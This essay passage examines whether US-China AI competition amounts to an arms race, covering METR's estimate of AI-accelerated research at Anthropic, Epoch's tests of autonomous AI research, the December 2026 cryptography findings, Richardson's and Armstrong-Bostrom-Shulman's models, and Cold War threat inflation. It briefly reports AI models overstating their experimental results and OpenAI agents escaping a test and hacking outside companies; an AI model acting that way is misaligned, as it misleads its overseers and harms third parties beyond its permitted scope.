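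METR has more direct evidence. Its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that extra computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year.

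The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to avoid helping other developers.

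*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer's page of comments begun in 2024, offers a good alternative explanation. The writer points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's pace should now level off, whereas if AI is the cause, it should keep rising.

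Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, expects it to keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. She adds that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR's reviewers were more cautious. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

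### What AI researchers still have to do themselves

AI has performed much less impressively in tests where it does research alone. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent one. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their own project.

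Both sets of findings can be right. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research time writing code and running experiments, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. People still do the other 40%, deciding what to try and judging the results, at the old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 46, so the laboratory works a little more than twice as fast even though its models don't generate good research ideas. But even if coding and experiments took no time at all, the project would still need 40 days, so the laboratory could work at most 2.5 times as fast as before. For a lead to keep growing by itself, AI would have to take over the remaining work, which is what Epoch tested.

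The gap with China is another test. Suppose Chinese models match American models from six months earlier. If American laboratories doubled their pace for a year while Chinese ones carried on as before, that lag would grow to nine months, and Chinese developers would need another 18 months at their usual pace to reach the latest American models. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about three to eight months, with no clear upward trend. American companies may be holding back more of their best models than before, which would hide some of the growth. More likely, Chinese developers sped up too, partly by using American models to write code and partly by copying.

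Followers can also move quickly without access to the original model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Once a developer knows that something is possible, it can skip most of the failed attempts. Copying helps less with chips, and a shortage of them could still hold followers back, which a rival's lead in models has not done.

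Even a long lead need not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it wasn't willing to use that advantage, so communist governments consolidated their power across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. A lead in hacking or code-breaking is easier to use, since the victim may never find out.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

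The closest thing to a real example is a joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 5 December 2026. Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are keeping their own methods secret. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Britain's NCSC, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

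This is how an AI lead could produce an intelligence advantage. An agency that learns of a weakness in encryption before its rivals do can try to read their messages while protecting its own government's. It can also try to decrypt messages it recorded years ago. ODNI had expected an "extraordinary" advantage of this kind to come from quantum computers, which no country has yet built on the necessary scale. AI may have produced a version of that advantage sooner, and the US government learned of the weakness first because the leading laboratories are American.

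However, the advantage may be small or brief. The companies and the NCSC say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat, and the Financial Times reported that the weaknesses don't break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. A mathematical weakness can reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave it needing far too much to be practical. China also uses its own encryption standards for much official traffic, and the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect those. No public evidence shows that American agencies have used the findings against anyone.

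The secret may not last either. Two companies found weaknesses independently at about the same time, which suggests that any laboratory with a similar model could do so. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, the companies also told Chinese researchers that there was something to find. If a Chinese laboratory were six months behind, it would find them around June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems to the newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of that year. Many hospitals, banks and water companies will take much longer, so American networks could still be vulnerable when China makes the same discovery.

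### Which parts of the claim hold up

There is good evidence that AI is useful in war and that it speeds up at least some AI research. The evidence doesn't yet support the further steps needed to conclude that a lead in AI would decide economic and military power. The table gives a verdict on each part of the claim and an observation that would change that verdict.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | What would change it |
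|---|---|---|
| The country with the best models gains most economically | Doubtful; Ding's history favours wide adoption | Faster productivity growth in the country with the better models, at similar levels of adoption |
| AI improves military performance | Supported in Ukraine, Gaza, Iraq and Syria | Countermeasures that cancel the gains for good |
| A lead of months gives a conventional military advantage | Doubtful, because armed forces adopt slowly | A war in which better general-purpose models beat larger numbers of drones and shells |
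| A lead of months gives an advantage in hacking and intelligence | Plausible | Proof that a state used such a lead, or that the December weaknesses have no practical use |
| AI speeds up AI research | Supported, though the best evidence comes from one company and the size is uncertain | A levelling-off at Anthropic, which would favour the one-off explanation |
| The lead therefore grows | Untested; the public lag hasn't clearly grown | A public lag of more than a year, or models that invent new training methods unaided |
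| The loser can't catch up | Untested | A well-funded rival that still can't match a capability several years after the leader |

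## Whether this is an arms race, and what the label does

Scholars of international relations usually reserve "arms race" for rivals that build up weapons rapidly in response to each other. By this definition, a country that hurriedly replaces its worn-out tanks isn't in an arms race unless it is responding to a rival's tanks. Two hostile countries that each add a few tanks a year aren't in one either, because their buildup is too slow.

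AI is growing fast in both the US and China, but it is much harder to show that each country is building it because the other is. Most of the money goes to chatbots, coding tools and data centres, which aren't weapons.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who pioneered modern weather forecasting, wrote the classic model of an arms race. It has two equations:

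dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of weapons, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those stocks change.

- **Reaction (ay and bx):** Each country adds weapons because the other has them. The more it fears its rival, the larger a or b is.
- **Burden (−mx and −ny):** Weapons cost money, so a large stock makes a country less willing to buy more.
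- **Standing motives (g and h):** These are reasons to arm even if the rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance or an ambition to expand.

If m and n are positive, the stocks settle when mn is greater than ab, meaning the burden outweighs the mutual fear. Suppose m, n, g and h are all 1. If a and b are 0.5, then mn is 1 and ab is 0.25, and both countries settle at a stock of 2. If a and b are 1.2, then ab is 1.44 and the stocks grow without limit. Starting from zero, each country's stock reaches about 32 after 10 units of time and about 268 after 20.

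One country can stop the growth by itself, but it ends up with fewer weapons than the other. If a stays at 1.2 but b falls to 0.5, ab is 0.6 and the race settles, with the calmer country at 3.75 and the more fearful one at 5.5.

The table shows what the terms might correspond to in AI.

| Term | Possible counterpart in AI | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | Compute, spending or military AI systems | Compute and spending roughly; military systems hardly at all |
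| a and b | How much more one country builds because the other has advanced | Poorly, because nobody can observe what it would have built otherwise |
| m and n | The cost of chips and electricity; opposition to data centres | Partly |
| g and h | Expected profit, national ambition, the dispute over Taiwan | Profit partly; the rest mostly from what leaders say |

Commercial investment differs from an arms race in several ways. Much of the largest American technology companies' spending belongs in g, the term that doesn't depend on a rival, because they expect customers to pay for their data centres. With no reaction to a rival (a = 0), m = 1 and g = 10, x still rises to 10, so rapid growth is poor evidence of a race.

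The burden term has a different problem, which is that a data centre, unlike a missile, can earn the money to build another one. If it earns more than it costs, m becomes negative and the build-up funds its own growth, whatever China does.

American companies also react mainly to each other. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a few technology companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google. For the arms race comparison to hold, x and y should also measure the same thing, but the Brookings podcast described two countries with different AI strategies.

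Richardson's equations have no term for export controls, which are meant to hold down a rival's stock rather than raise one's own. Yet China has reacted to the controls with a huge programme to make its own chips. This fits better with a security dilemma, in which one state takes a step for its own safety and another feels less safe as a result and responds in kind.

The term "arms race" is easiest to defend for drones, targeting software and hacking tools, where armed forces and spies do watch each other. Even there, purchasing records show what the Chinese military buys but not whether it is responding to American purchases.

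### Racing to the precipice

In Richardson's model, countries fear being outgunned. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different danger, that competitors rush and build unsafe AI.

In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

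Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. It keeps cutting as long as the first effect is worth more to it. A large µ reduces the temptation, because differences in capability then matter more than cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, for three states of knowledge. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

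| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities raises the risk because a leader can see when a rival is close. When all capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster, since a rival that took no precautions could overtake a more careful leader. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken. Teams without this knowledge can't tell whether the race is close, so they have less reason to take risks.

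An estimate that Chinese models are three months behind is information of this kind. But governments can't do much to suppress it, because anyone can test a released model. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust. Their result concerns knowledge of who is ahead. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up would share warnings about accidents, which needn't reveal who is ahead.

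The percentages illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything, which is one of the claims in dispute. Its teams choose once and never learn from a smaller accident, while real laboratories release new models every few months. The model also has no government. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposed adding a regulator and pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their products to work. For example, few companies would pay for a coding agent that deletes their files.

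### The bomber and missile gaps

Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Two American scares of the 1950s are good test cases because the government has since declassified many of its estimates.

The bomber gap began at a Moscow air display in July 1955, where the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this gave the impression of at least 20 operational aircraft, which implied a total of up to 40 once analysts allowed for those under repair. A series of overestimates followed. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House note by the president's son, records that in 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, and that a year later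 it expected 100 to 200.

In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers. The pictures helped the White House refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. But the White House kept the pictures secret, so most members of Congress could not tell why the CIA was lowering its bomber estimates. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) notes that President Eisenhower "took heavy flak" for playing down the threat.

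The missile gap was a larger error. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a top secret memo from May 1961, lists the agencies' earlier forecasts of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready on launchers. The last row gives American intelligence's estimate once it had better information.

| Who made the estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
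| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimates | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The September 1961 figure comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a national estimate that made a "sharp downward revision". The 1963 figure comes from another estimate that the State Department has published. By these numbers, the CIA's forecast for 1961 was six to 15 times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was at least twice too high. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, there was a missile gap by 1959, but it was in America's favour.

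The missile gap error lasted partly because it began with a real shock. The CIA's talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but that the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight from the summer of 1957 caused it. The CIA was defending its own record, but the forecasts would have been less believable without Sputnik. Analysts also had little information about the programme they were forecasting. In April 1960, 17 months before the sharp revision of the estimates, a group from the armed services, the CIA and the NSA reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site.

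Interests and secrecy made things worse. The highest forecasts came from the Air Force, which would operate many of the bombers and missiles bought in response, and the lowest came from the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. The forecasters may all have been sincere, since people can believe what suits their employer. Eisenhower knew from the U-2 photographs that the Soviet leader was exaggerating, but he wouldn't show them to his opponents, who didn't accept his reassurances.

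Outsiders can test most American and Chinese models, so the gap between them differs from the missile gap. The missile gap is a closer parallel for matters outsiders can't inspect, including smuggled chips, secret laboratories and the Chinese military's use of AI. For those, it helps to ask whether an agency has counted something or is forecasting it, and whether the same agency would get the money to respond.

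### When rivals were underestimated

Governments also make the opposite mistake and underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. American concern about Soviet missiles also came late. Parkinson and Potter (1975) write in *Closing the Missile Gap* that the CIA drafted its first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles in 1954. American policymakers and analysts did not begin to worry that the Soviet programme had overtaken their own until 1957, the year the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test.

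The two errors were connected, because people who had just been surprised by a rival were more willing to believe the inflated forecasts that followed. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many Americans in the same way in January 2025. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company had thought for more than a year that DeepSeek was probably China's most capable developer. Specialists had noticed DeepSeek, so the alarm was partly a result of how few other people had been paying attention.

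### Who gains from the label

Security agencies and armed forces can gain money and authority from an arms race. Released files show fairly clearly that the Air Force hoped to do so in the 1950s. No comparable files have come out about the agencies' judgements on Chinese AI, and if any exist, their release may take decades.

AI companies use the US-China contest to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic supports chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 it didn't sign an open letter defending the tradition of building on existing technologies. Three days later it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warned of authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's. It denied ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and says this would keep America ahead. Parekh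 (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, describes the two companies' chief executives as having been on opposite sides all year.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies do. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred any majority Chinese-owned company, wherever it operated, which lost it customers.

The arms race label helps opponents of regulation because it makes almost any delay look like conceding to China. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Leavy (2026) took President Trump's side against him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The label also helps advocates of regulation, who can argue that a dangerous race needs oversight.

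Some critics think Amodei benefits both ways. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race", and he doesn't want its chief executive to decide how fast others may go. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Amodei warns of AI-powered dictatorship and also cites China as a reason for his company to help the US government.

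Many people use the "arms race" label for different purposes, so knowing who gains from a claim is a reason to check it but rarely enough to reject it. The US Air Force stood to gain a lot from warnings about the Soviet threat in 1957, and the Soviet Union did launch an ICBM that year.

### What the label has done to policy

The effects are easiest to document where officials gave the race as their reason. The White House did so in its July 2025 AI plan, which called for less regulation. In a December 2025 order to curb state AI laws, Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome rules to win. The administration already disliked regulation and might have done the same without China, but it could cite the race as a reason that many Democrats also accept.

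The "arms race" label has also contributed to American chip controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread belief in Washington that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins. It traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling computing power.

US officials have intervened at home despite talk of a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos in April pushed the Trump administration into an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked at least two outside companies.

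On 28 July, a week after that disclosure, employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Asking for these tools makes sense if the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

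In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside each laboratory, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wanted to do so without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". On 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called for laws. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally, and admit evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors. The laws would also let the government block training runs as well as releases. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

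Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states such as China must not build powerful AI first. He would slow down instead, while holding safety talks with Beijing and keeping export controls. He praises the incident hotline with China, but Chinese officials could reasonably read the package as an American attempt to slow down without losing the lead.

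The waiting period shows why he needs the controls. One wait could use up much of America's lead, though less if staff kept working with the older model. Companies would then have to wait again with the next model. So a government that wants both the delay and the lead has to slow China down or persuade it to wait too.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the big companies they are supposed to restrain. His reason, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is about cost, not China. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models".

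Sacks is right about the economics. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, and half at one that earns $40 million. But Amodei's proposal is aimed at frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model for a hospital's billing department might never have to pay, depending on where Congress sets the threshold. If the threshold is high, Sacks's objection is much weaker, but the rules may not cover dangerous models that people can download and modify.

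OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. By early December none of this had become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

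### The risk of refusing to compete

China can be a real rival even if the race is exaggerated. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Yet Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and thinks democracies need enough capability to deter an attack. Chinese hackers were inside American water and power networks before today's AI models existed, and pausing American AI development wouldn't remove them.

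The precipice model can also support staying in the race. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.9, 0.8 and 0.7, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. The leader is 1.1 ahead, so it can be completely safe and still win. If it withdraws for fear of a race, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and accepts a 90% chance of disaster. But if the original leader had been only 0.1 ahead, staying in would have been just as dangerous.

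Some ways of competing provoke less of a response than others. If an American utility repairs the flaws that Volt Typhoon uses, China loses an option for sabotage but faces no new threat to its own power grid. A stronger American hacking tool might deter an attack, but it would also give Beijing a reason to build a stronger tool of its own.
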